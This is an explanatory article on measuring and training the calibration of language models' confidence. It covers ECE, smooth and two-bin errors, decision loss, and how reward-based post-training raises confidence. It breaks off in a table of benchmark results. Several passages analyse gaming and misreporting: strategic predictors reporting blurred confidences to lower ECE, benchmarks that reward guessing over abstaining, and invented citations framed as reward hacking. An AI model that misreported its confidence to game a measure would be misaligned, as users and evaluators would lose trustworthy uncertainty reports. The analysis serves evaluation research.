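Changing a model's confidences by 0.001 can raise its ECE from 0 to about half of the maximum of 1. Suppose a model gets two questions equally often, and always answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. If it gives both answers a confidence of 0.5, half of the answers at that confidence are right, so the ECE is 0. If it instead gives the right answer a confidence of 0.499 and the wrong one 0.501, each confidence value belongs to a single question, with an accuracy of 1 or 0. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.501 for both questions, and so the ECE is also 0.501.

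The direction in which the scores move makes almost no difference to ECE. In Gopalan and Hu's version, the right answer's score moves up and the wrong answer's moves down. This turns a useless predictor into one with an AUROC of 1, but its ECE still rises from 0 to just under 0.5.

Binning doesn't fix this. With ten bins of equal width, the edge at 0.5 separates 0.499 from 0.501, and the ECE is 0.501. With fifteen, the middle bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533 and holds both values, so the ECE is 0. Any even number of bins gives the first result and any odd number gives the second, as long as the bins are wider than the gap between the two confidences.

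A measure that changes only slightly when the confidences do would avoid the problem. The most direct one is the *distance to calibration*, which Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran proposed in 2023. It is the average change in confidence needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor:

$$\text{dCE}(c) = \min_{q \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|c(x) - q(x)\bigr|,$$

where $c(x)$ is the confidence on question $x$ and $q$ ranges over all calibrated predictors for the same questions. In the example, the constant 0.5 is calibrated and lies 0.001 away, so the distance is 0.001.

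A log of confidences and correctness labels doesn't determine this distance. Suppose half of the answers in a log have confidence 0.375, the other half have 0.625, and half of each group are right. If the questions can't be distinguished in any other way, the only calibrated predictor assigns 0.5 to all of them, and the distance is 0.125. But the low group might contain some questions, a tenth of the whole log, that the model always gets right, and the high group another tenth that it always gets wrong. Changing the confidence to 0.5 on only these questions leaves the rest of each group with an accuracy equal to its confidence. The distance is then 0.025, although the log is the same. Gopalan and Hu show that no measure based on confidences and labels alone can distinguish a distance of $\eta$ from one of $2\eta^2$.

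The *smooth calibration error*, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, needs only the log. It multiplies each difference between label and confidence by a weight that depends on the confidence, and looks for the weights that make the average as large as possible:

$$\text{smCE} = \max_{w}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(c)\,(y - c)\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

The weights lie between −1 and 1, and the weights of two confidences may differ by no more than the confidences do. Without the second restriction, the best weights would be 1 wherever confidence is too low and −1 wherever it is too high, and the formula would give the ECE.

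In the example, the difference $y - c$ is 0.501 at confidence 0.499 and −0.501 at 0.501. An unrestricted weight could be 1 at the first value and −1 at the second. In the smooth version, the two weights can differ by at most 0.002, so the error is at most ½ × 0.501 × 0.002, or about 0.0005. More generally, Gopalan and Hu report that the smooth error is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance to calibration that fits the log.

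For the thousand answers of the first section, the smooth error is 0.056, compared with an ECE of 0.065 and an overconfidence of 0.055. The smooth error is lower than the ECE because the restriction on its weights lets part of the underconfidence at 0.55 offset the overconfidence at 0.80. The two measures are therefore not on the same scale, and a smooth error below the ECE doesn't mean that the model is better calibrated than the ECE suggests.

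### Comparing models of different accuracy

If two models state a confidence of 0.95 for every answer, one with an accuracy of 0.90 has an ECE of 0.05, and one with an accuracy of 0.70 has an ECE of 0.25. Neither model's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their Brier scores also differ. For a constant confidence $q$ and accuracy $a$, the Brier score is $q^2 + a(1-2q)$, which is 0.093 for the first model and 0.273 for the second.

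*When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, from June 2026, tests how much this affects published comparisons. Each comparison is between a smaller and a larger open model, or between a model's reasoning mode and its quicker mode. Eight such pairs were tested on five sets of questions. Across the 40 combinations, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.670, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.81 to −0.45. Models with a larger lead in accuracy therefore tended to have a larger apparent lead in calibration.

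The study then repeats the comparisons under three kinds of control, which it calls ACE, for accuracy-controlled evaluation:

- **Instance-aligned:** the comparison uses only questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This kept a median of 78 per cent of the questions.
- **Distribution-aligned:** the more accurate model's answers receive weights that bring its accuracy down to the other's. To go from 0.90 to 0.70, each right answer counts 0.78 times and each wrong answer three times. The two models at a constant 0.95 then both have an ECE of 0.25.
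- **Candidate-aligned:** both models rate the same pool of answers, which contains the answers of each.

Across 120 comparisons using three confidence signals (stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten samples), the model with the lower raw ECE still ranked better under all three controls in only 28.3 per cent. The ranking reversed in 0 to 53 per cent of comparisons between larger and smaller models, depending on the signal, measure and control, and in up to 65 per cent of those between reasoning and quicker modes. Reversals were much more common when the accuracies differed by more than 0.1. In 79.2 per cent of cases, the instance-aligned and distribution-aligned controls agreed on whether the raw ranking reversed, while the candidate-aligned control differed from them more often.

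These figures are a good reason to doubt a headline such as "reasoning improves calibration" when reasoning also improved accuracy. But they don't show that the raw ranking was wrong, because the controls can penalize a model for being calibrated. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and always states 0.90 confidence, and another is right 70 per cent of the time and always states 0.70. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the first model's answers to an accuracy of 0.70 leaves its confidence at 0.90, so its ECE becomes 0.20 and it ranks below the second. The control doesn't change the model's confidence on right answers or on wrong ones, but a calibrated model with higher accuracy should be more confident overall.

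The choice of comparison therefore depends on its purpose. An operator who has to use a model's confidences without adjusting them, on the operator's own questions, needs the raw gap, even if it is small because the model is accurate. A researcher comparing how well two models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones should control for accuracy or compare AUROCs. The study recommends using the distribution-aligned version by default and the instance-aligned version as a check. It covers only open models and leaves for later work whether its rankings predict how well an operator can withhold doubtful answers.

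### When a false report scores better

Because every real log is finite, a model can also get a lower expected ECE by reporting less informative confidences instead of its true chances of being right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, with a 0.4 chance of being right on each of 100 of them and a 0.6 chance on each of the others. If it reports exactly these chances, its expected ECE is about 0.039. If it reports 0.5 for every question, its expected ECE is about 0.028.

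The cause is chance variation within groups. In a group of 100 answers, the share of right ones typically differs from the true rate by about four percentage points. The ECE takes the absolute value of each group's gap, so a surplus of right answers in one group can offset a shortage in the other only if the groups are merged first.

This problem gets worse as the reports get finer. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Almost surely no two are equal, so each report from a truthful predictor forms its own group, with an accuracy of 0 or 1. Without bins, the truthful predictor's ECE is at least 1/3 however many events there are, while the ECE of a constant 0.5 shrinks towards zero as events are added. They also prove that, under the calibration measures known before theirs, including the smooth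 calibration error, replacing all of a predictor's reports with their average never raises its error on any sample. A developer who tries several ways of adjusting confidences and keeps the one with the lowest test ECE is therefore likely to favour those that blur real differences between answers.

The Brier score doesn't have this fault. In the example, its expected value is 0.24 for the true report and 0.25 for the constant. But it stays at 0.24 for a perfectly calibrated predictor however long the log is, so it doesn't measure miscalibration alone. Hartline and colleagues wanted a measure that is lowest in expectation for the true probabilities, goes to zero for calibrated predictors as the sample grows, and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones.

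Their solution, published in August 2025, is the *averaged two-bin calibration error*, or ATB. It splits the confidences into two bins at a random point $t$ between 0 and 1, adds up the differences between confidence and label in each bin, squares the two sums, and averages over all positions of the split:

$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,c_i < t}(c_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2 + \Bigl(\sum_{i:\,c_i \ge t}(c_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2\right)\right].$$

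The measure is truthful because it squares the error in each bin. The variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances, so chance contributes the same amount to the expected score wherever the split falls. If $p_i$ is the true probability for case $i$, that amount is $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, which does not depend on the reports. The rest of the expected score is the sum of the squared biases in the bins, which is zero for a truthful report. Merging groups therefore no longer improves the expected score.

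For the 200 questions, the truthful predictor's expected score is just the chance part, 0.0012. The constant 0.5 has the same expected score, because it is 0.1 too high for 100 questions and 0.1 too low for the other 100, and these errors cancel within its single bin. If the 200 questions are instead a random sample from a population with equal shares of both kinds, the number of each kind varies and the errors no longer cancel exactly. The constant's expected score then rises to 0.00125, which is worse than the truthful predictor's.

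All this assumes that the predictor commits to its reports before seeing any outcome. A forecasting system that learns the results as it goes can use later reports to offset earlier errors. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a series in three blocks of equal length: fair coin flips, then events that certainly won't happen, then events that certainly will. Suppose each block has 100 events and 56 of the coins come up heads. A truthful predictor reports 0.5 for each flip and is left with a gap of six percentage points in that group. A strategic one can also report 0.5 for twelve of the events it knows won't happen. Then 56 of the 112 events given a 0.5 occur, and the ECE is zero.

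Gokul and colleagues prove that no calibration measure for sequential prediction can be exactly truthful and also distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated predictors, even if the outcomes are independent. Their argument uses rare histories, such as a run of fair coins that all come up tails, followed by an equally long run of events that are certain to happen. Reporting the true probabilities leaves a record that looks badly miscalibrated, since events given a probability of 0.5 never happened. Reporting 0.5 throughout leaves a record that looks perfect, so a measure that rewards calibrated records and ignores the order of events will give it a better score. The full proof extends the argument to measures that take the order into account.

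Misreporting does little practical damage. The gain it guarantees shrinks exponentially with the length of the series, and Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which honest reporting is very nearly optimal. This form of gaming isn't possible in an audit that collects all of a model's confidences before labelling any answers.

### What a confidence is worth to someone acting on it

Suppose that acting on a right answer gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses nine. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, acting on it gains $p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$ units on average, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.9. In the thousand-answer example, an operator with these stakes acts on the 600 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and expects to gain 300 units. But only 90% of these answers are right, so the 540 right answers gain 540 units, the 60 wrong ones lose 540, and the net gain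 is zero.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) separates two guarantees that perfect calibration gives to anyone who takes the confidences at face value. "No surprises" means that the average result matches what the confidences led the person to expect. "No regrets" means that no other rule based on the same confidences would have done better. The operator above expected 300 units and got zero, but has no regret, because leaving the answers alone would also have brought zero. If a wrong answer lost twelve units, the threshold would be 0.923, and the operator would still act and lose 180 units that a better rule would have saved. If it lost four, the operator would rightly act and gain 300 units. The same five-point gap is harmful only when the decision threshold lies between the confidence and the accuracy.

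The *calibration decision loss*, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the largest such regret over all possible decisions:

$$\text{CDL} = \sup_{u}\Bigl(\max_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\sigma(c), y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\sigma_u(c), y)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $u$ is a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and the outcome, $\sigma$ is any rule that turns a confidence into an action, and $\sigma_u$ is the rule that would be best if every confidence were the true probability. For the thousand answers, the worst decision is one with a threshold of 0.8, like the operator's in the first section. That operator could do 150 units of avoidable damage by trusting the confidences. Dividing this by 1,000 answers, and then by 4 so that the worst single outcome counts as 1, gives a calibration decision loss of 0.0375.

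The ECE limits this loss but doesn't determine it. Gopalan and Hu give the relation as

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE},$$

and show with two examples that both ends are essentially reachable. Suppose a predictor always says 0.50 and the true rate is 0.55. Its ECE is 0.05 and its decision loss is 0.10, because someone betting at even odds picks the wrong side every time. Now suppose that the confidences are spread evenly from 0.05 to 1 and each is 0.05 too high. The ECE is again 0.05, but the decision loss is below 0.003. Any one threshold now separates confidence from accuracy for only a small share of the cases, and most of those lie close to it. Stated confidences, which tend to pile up on a few values, are closer to the first case, so an error of a given size can do more harm than it would if the values were spread out.

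A predictor with a low smooth calibration error can still lead to bad decisions. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a weather predictor that gives a 50.01 per cent chance of rain on days when it stays dry and 49.99 per cent on days when it rains. Its smooth calibration error is close to zero, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50 per cent will carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy one. The problem does show up in the ECE, which is about 0.5.

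A decision-maker can avoid most of this loss by adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, prove that a small smooth error then guarantees a small loss, with a bound that grows with the square root of the error. For the two questions forecast at 0.499 and 0.501, random noise of up to 0.022 in either direction would make someone with a threshold of 0.5 choose correctly about 48 per cent of the time instead of never, which is roughly as often as with a constant forecast of 0.5.

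The full calibration decision loss is as discontinuous as the ECE, and *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* shows that no finite sample is enough to estimate it for arbitrary confidences. Estimation becomes feasible if the comparison is limited to rules that adjust the confidences without changing their order, or that switch between rising and falling only a few times. This restriction is mild because common recalibration methods keep the order. An operator with one known decision can ignore the worst case and calculate the loss at the actual costs, as in the umbrella and damage examples.

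### How people read a confidence label

All these calculations assume that a person or program compares the confidence with a threshold. Software does this exactly, but members of the public may not, as an experiment with 5,151 American users of AI suggests. In *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each participant a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either correct or wrong, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw no indicator, some saw only sources, and the rest saw high or low confidence as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or wording next to the sources.

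High confidence raised the average rating of the answer's accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The type of indicator also had small effects on trust, which was lowest for percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust, but correctness changed trust by almost two standard deviations. Confidence still had some effect, as trust fell furthest when a wrong answer had come with high confidence.

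The effects may be weak partly because people disagree about what the number means. In eight interviews that Warren and colleagues held beforehand, some people took a percentage as the chance of the answer being right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source, and one thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its work. Several switched between readings during the interview. Someone who thinks 85 per cent means "already checked" will check the answer less than they should, even if the number is well calibrated.

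The experiment is weaker evidence about decisions. Participants rated a single screenshot and had nothing to gain or lose. Both confidence levels appeared with right and wrong answers alike, so the indicator carried no useful information and it was reasonable to ignore it. Calibration seems to matter more when people have a task to do. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's help, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20 per cent. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people predict whether an AI would be correct, with confidence signals that were standard, too high, too low or reversed. Participants learned robustly with repeated experience. Regular users may therefore learn to correct for a miscalibrated model, but someone who asks a single medical question doesn't have that experience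 to draw on.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what someone will do with the result.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which answers to check | AUROC | It gives no meaning to a confidence of, say, 0.9 |
| Reading a confidence as a probability | Reliability diagram with ECE | The bins, and a constant or nearly constant confidence |
| Making one decision with known costs | Average loss at those costs | The result holds only for that decision |
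| Serving many users with unknown costs | Calibration decision loss, limited to order-preserving adjustments | It describes the worst case, which few users may face |
| Tracking a model whose confidences shift slightly | Smooth calibration error | A low value doesn't protect someone with a sharp threshold |
| Comparing models of different accuracy | Accuracy, raw ECE and an accuracy-controlled comparison | The control can penalize a calibrated model |
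| Selecting or tuning a source of confidence | Brier score | It mixes calibration with discrimination |
| Testing calibration without rewarding false reports | Averaged two-bin error | Its values are on a squared scale and look very small |

An operator who can report only two numbers should probably choose the Brier score and the loss at the threshold in use. A model that gives every answer the same confidence can't score well on both unless its answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

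## Why are pretrained models often calibrated, and what does later training change?

Developers train base models to predict text, without using any calibration measure. The models are often well calibrated anyway because of their training loss. Post-training usually replaces that loss with a reward, and calibration then tends to get worse, though not always and by varying amounts.

### The loss and the 70 per cent answer

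Pretraining minimizes the *cross-entropy loss*: the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose the training text contains many questions on which a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.70, but the text has that answer in only 60 per cent of them. If the model gave the answer a probability of $q$ instead, the part of the loss that depends on $q$ would be

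$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q).$$

The expected log loss is 0.696 at $q = 0.70$ and reaches its minimum of 0.673 at $q = 0.60$. A model that stays at 0.70 could therefore reduce its loss by lowering its confidence, without any new knowledge.

The same point holds at every confidence level. Multiply the weight of the favoured answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1. At $\tau = 0$, the loss changes at the rate

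$$\frac{dL}{d\tau} = \text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

So the loss is flat only where confidence equals accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue similarly for a weaker condition. They rescale the probabilities of all texts above a single probability threshold, and show that the slope of the loss is the difference between the model's total probability for those texts and their share of the training text.

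A model can have a low loss without being knowledgeable. A base model asked for a birthday it has never seen could give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It would be calibrated, though nearly every date it produced would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur only once in its training data.

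### From tokens to meanings

Cross-entropy applies to tokens, but an operator usually cares about what an answer means. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) suggest how calibration could carry over from tokens to meanings. They group a model's possible answers by meaning and take the probability of the largest group as the confidence, which they estimate from the agreement among 50 sampled answers. The correctness label records whether the most common answer is right, so it can differ from the label of any single response.

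Nakkiran and colleagues first prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no reweighting of a certain kind lowers its loss. The reweighting may depend only on the model's confidence, and it must multiply the probabilities of all strings with the top meaning by the same factor. For example, it could multiply them by 0.64 wherever confidence is 0.70, which lowers the confidence to 0.60 once all probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. They call a model that no such reweighting can improve *locally loss-optimal*. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if it is nearly optimal in this way.

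The argument then assumes that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Nobody has proved this for real language models. In the nearest result, Błasiok and others show, roughly, that if small networks can represent a set of changes, those changes can't improve the best of a family of slightly larger networks. The assumption is fairly modest, since it allows the model to have room for improvement as long as the remaining improvements are hard to learn.

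It remains to ask whether this particular reweighting is easy for a model that writes one token at a time. Suppose the question is where a minor painter was born. The model opens with "Lyon" with probability 0.5, "In" with 0.4 and "Nantes" with 0.1, and after "In" it continues with either city equally often. The probability of Lyon as a meaning is 0.7. To lower it to 0.6, the model must change its first token, before it has named any city, according to

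$$p'(w) \propto p(w)\,\bigl[1 + (f-1)\,g(w)\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the factor 0.64, and $g(w)$ is the chance that the answer will mean Lyon if the next token is $w$. This chance is 1 for "Lyon", 0.5 for "In" and 0 for "Nantes". The new probabilities are about 0.43, 0.44 and 0.13. To compute them, a model needs an estimate of how likely an answer that starts with "In" is to mean Lyon.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities if it is given these chances at every point of the answer. The change is therefore simple to represent, but the proof doesn't show that training will find it, so they only conjecture that a base model will be calibrated by meaning on a set of questions if it can easily predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. The model doesn't need to know which meaning is correct. The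 questions must also resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on a test built around common human misconceptions.

### What 650 tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture's predictions in more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics sets, one at grade-school level and one mostly at competition level, and two factual sets, one of which contained questions selected for difficulty. Each prompt contained five examples and led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, on the mathematics sets, after step-by-step reasoning.

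Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Calibration was about equally good for short answers and full sentences, as expected if it depends on an answer's meaning rather than its wording. Model size also made little difference. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were calibrated too, and calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy across base models. Earlier studies found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so that trend may apply to confidence in answer letters but not in meanings.

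The same base models that were calibrated when they answered a mathematics problem immediately became underconfident when they worked through it first. The conjecture accounts for this, because a model that needs the working to find the answer can't predict its answer beforehand, and so can't make the adjustment from the first token. The error is towards underconfidence because confidence is the share of sampled solutions that give the most common answer, while the label records only whether that answer is right. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right number and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the confidence is 0.6 but the most common answer is right. When this happens on most problems, accuracy approaches 100 per cent while confidence stays much lower.

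Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder set. Today's reasoning models belong to this group, for which the theory does not guarantee calibration.

A more direct test used a small add-on, trained for five Qwen2.5 base models, to predict immediately the answer each model would eventually give. Calibration was poor where these predictions were poor, which happened with step-by-step reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The pattern rests on only fifteen combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one problem set. The test needs no correctness labels, so in principle an operator with access to a base model could use it to guess where calibration will fail.

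### Before and after post-training

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), which tested GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. The pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007. After post-training with reinforcement learning, the ECE was 0.074.

That is a tenfold increase, but from a very low starting point, and the probabilities still had some value after a rise of seven percentage points. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55 per cent of the time.

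*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of post-training on newer open models from that of the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The researchers tested the base and post-trained versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU. They computed ECE and Brier score from the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one.

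| Average over six models | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, without chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The Brier score got worse even though accuracy improved, so the damage to the probabilities outweighed the gain in correct answers. These are averages, and individual models varied widely. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters went from an ECE of 0.057 to 0.109, while the smallest Gemma went from 0.062 to 0.421. Post-training harmed calibration in all six models, but these results are a poor guide to how much it would harm another model.

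P(True) and stated confidence also became worse calibrated when the models judged each of the four options in turn, partly because models assign higher confidence to answers presented as their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the user's turn to the model's turn, average confidence rose by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale.

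### Why a reward for being right raises confidence

It seems natural to expect that rewarding correct answers would also correct the probabilities. The 60 per cent example shows why it doesn't. Take questions on which a model can't do better than favour answer A, which is right in 60 per cent of cases, over answer B, which is right in the rest. If the model gives A with probability $q$ and earns one point for a right response, its expected reward is

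$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

Cross-entropy was best at $q = 0.6$, but the reward is highest at $q = 1$. A calibrated model averages 0.52 points per question, while one that always says A averages 0.60. The training that raises accuracy therefore also drives the probability of A to 1, although A is still right only 60 per cent of the time. In the terms of the first section, correctness is not a proper scoring rule for the probabilities that produce the answers.

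Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, consider a single question with several correct responses. The expected reward is the total probability of the correct responses, so a model can maximize it by putting all its probability on one of them. Their proposition that every optimum has this form is too strong, because spreading the probability over several correct responses earns the same reward. Still, the reward includes no penalty for concentrating probability on one correct response.

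In practice, developers restrain the process by penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the result as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best distribution is

$$\pi(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model and $r$ the average reward of response $y$. Start from a calibrated 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to about 11, which is a probability of 0.92. The penalty stops the model short of certainty, but it doesn't keep it calibrated.

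The results of the experiment by Ma, Wen and colleagues match what the algebra suggests. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, a method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same question. On problems from a 2024 competition, mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and almost all variation between answers disappeared. The part of the ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Most of that error predated the experiment, since Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training. The experiment therefore shows a reward making overconfidence worse, but doesn't show where the overconfidence first came from.

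Preference training bases the reward on human choices between responses instead of correctness, and it can concentrate probability even faster. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equal probability, and people prefer A in 80 per cent of comparisons. Under the usual model of such choices, the reward difference is $\ln 4$. By the formula above, the odds of A become $4^{1/\beta}$, which is four to one at $\beta = 1$ but more than a million to one at $\beta = 0.1$, even though people preferred B in a fifth of comparisons. Real training stops well before this limit, but it moves in that direction.

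People's preferences may also have little to do with correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and others, who found that reward models, the networks that score responses in place of human judges during training, often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and a version further trained on preferences with a method called DPO. The preference-trained model was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since fine-tuning on examples still uses cross-entropy. The test covered only one lineage, however, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the variety of a model's output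 fell at every stage of post-training, including fine-tuning on examples.

### Does the incentive to guess explain overconfidence?

Kalai and colleagues blame a different part of the process, the benchmarks developers use to choose between models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

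The *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, but also the number of right ones. A developer who made any of these models abstain this way would therefore have lowered its score on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

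The proposed remedy is to have the question itself state the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the rule from the first section, a penalty of three points means that answering is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 0.75.

This explains well why models answer when they should decline, but it explains much less about their confidence. A model that answers every question and adds "30 per cent sure" gets the same accuracy score as one that adds "95 per cent sure", because the grading ignores stated confidence. The evidence better supports Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's version of the argument, which is that training improves what developers measure, and they generally don't measure calibration. That explains why training doesn't encourage honest confidence, but something else must be raising confidence, such as reward models that give higher scores to confident prose.

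Better grading would not fix the token probabilities either. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns 0.75. If the model has an answer that is right 80 per cent of the time and gives it with probability $q$, its expected score is $0.8q + 0.75(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The model would answer exactly when it should, but it would still assign a probability of 1 to answers that are right only 80 per cent of the time.

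Some papers add to the confusion by using "calibration" to mean matching the distribution of the training text. Kalai and colleagues use this sense when they write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated, as did the earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) when it described post-training as trading calibration for fewer hallucinations. A model that replaces invented birthdays with "I don't know" no longer matches the training text, but its confidence in the answers it does give can still match their accuracy.

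*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes a different objection to the incentive account, arguing that a language model never chooses between answering and abstaining because it can only generate text, so changing the rewards can't remove hallucination. This is hard to square with evidence that training can make a model more or less likely to generate "I don't know", which is also text. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, and found that the size of the reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut errors significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

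*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) raises a more careful objection. A model may invent a reference because it can't retrieve the real one or because training has rewarded it for not abstaining. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. The study proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real works with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs.

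### Post-training that doesn't do the harm

If the loss matters more than the stage of training, later training with cross-entropy should harm calibration less than training with a reward, and may even improve it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared the two on classification tasks, starting from models whose confidence already clustered near 1. Fine-tuning on the correct decisions with cross-entropy made the confidence more reliable. GRPO, which trains on a reward, left confidence close to 1 on most predictions but gave 3 per cent better accuracy on average. Only the models trained with GRPO could reason before deciding, so the gain in accuracy may come more from the reasoning than from the reward.

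*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested LLaVA and Qwen-VL models, which read images as well as text, before and after fine-tuning on sets of questions about pictures. Calibration got worse on some sets and better on others, and improvements were more common.

Training can also reward calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model when agreement among its sampled answers tracks correctness. Ma, Wen and colleagues rewarded the stated confidence separately from the answer, which lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on mathematics from 0.435 to 0.128.

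Even when post-training makes a model's probabilities too high, they may still be higher for the answers that are more likely to be correct. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) found that the probabilities of chat models on multiple-choice questions were miscalibrated but still predicted which answers were correct. The miscalibration may therefore matter little to an operator who uses confidence only to rank answers for checking.

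## How well calibrated are current models and agents?

Post-training harms some models' calibration much more than others', so nobody can infer a model's calibration from how its developer trained it. An operator needs measurements of that particular model on questions like those it will answer in use. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, had a calibration error of about 9 percentage points on one set of questions in 2026 and 51 on another. Both figures are based on the confidence the model stated, as are most of the figures below.

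### Fifteen models and a random guesser

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 four-option questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote the questions themselves and keep them private, so that the answers can't end up in training data. There are fifty questions of each of four kinds: puzzles about moving objects, calculations in several steps, exact words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Every model answered the whole set three times and gave each answer a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess.

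Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent confidence. The table shows those five models, along with four of the better ones and a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column shows the Brier score each would have had by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

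| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
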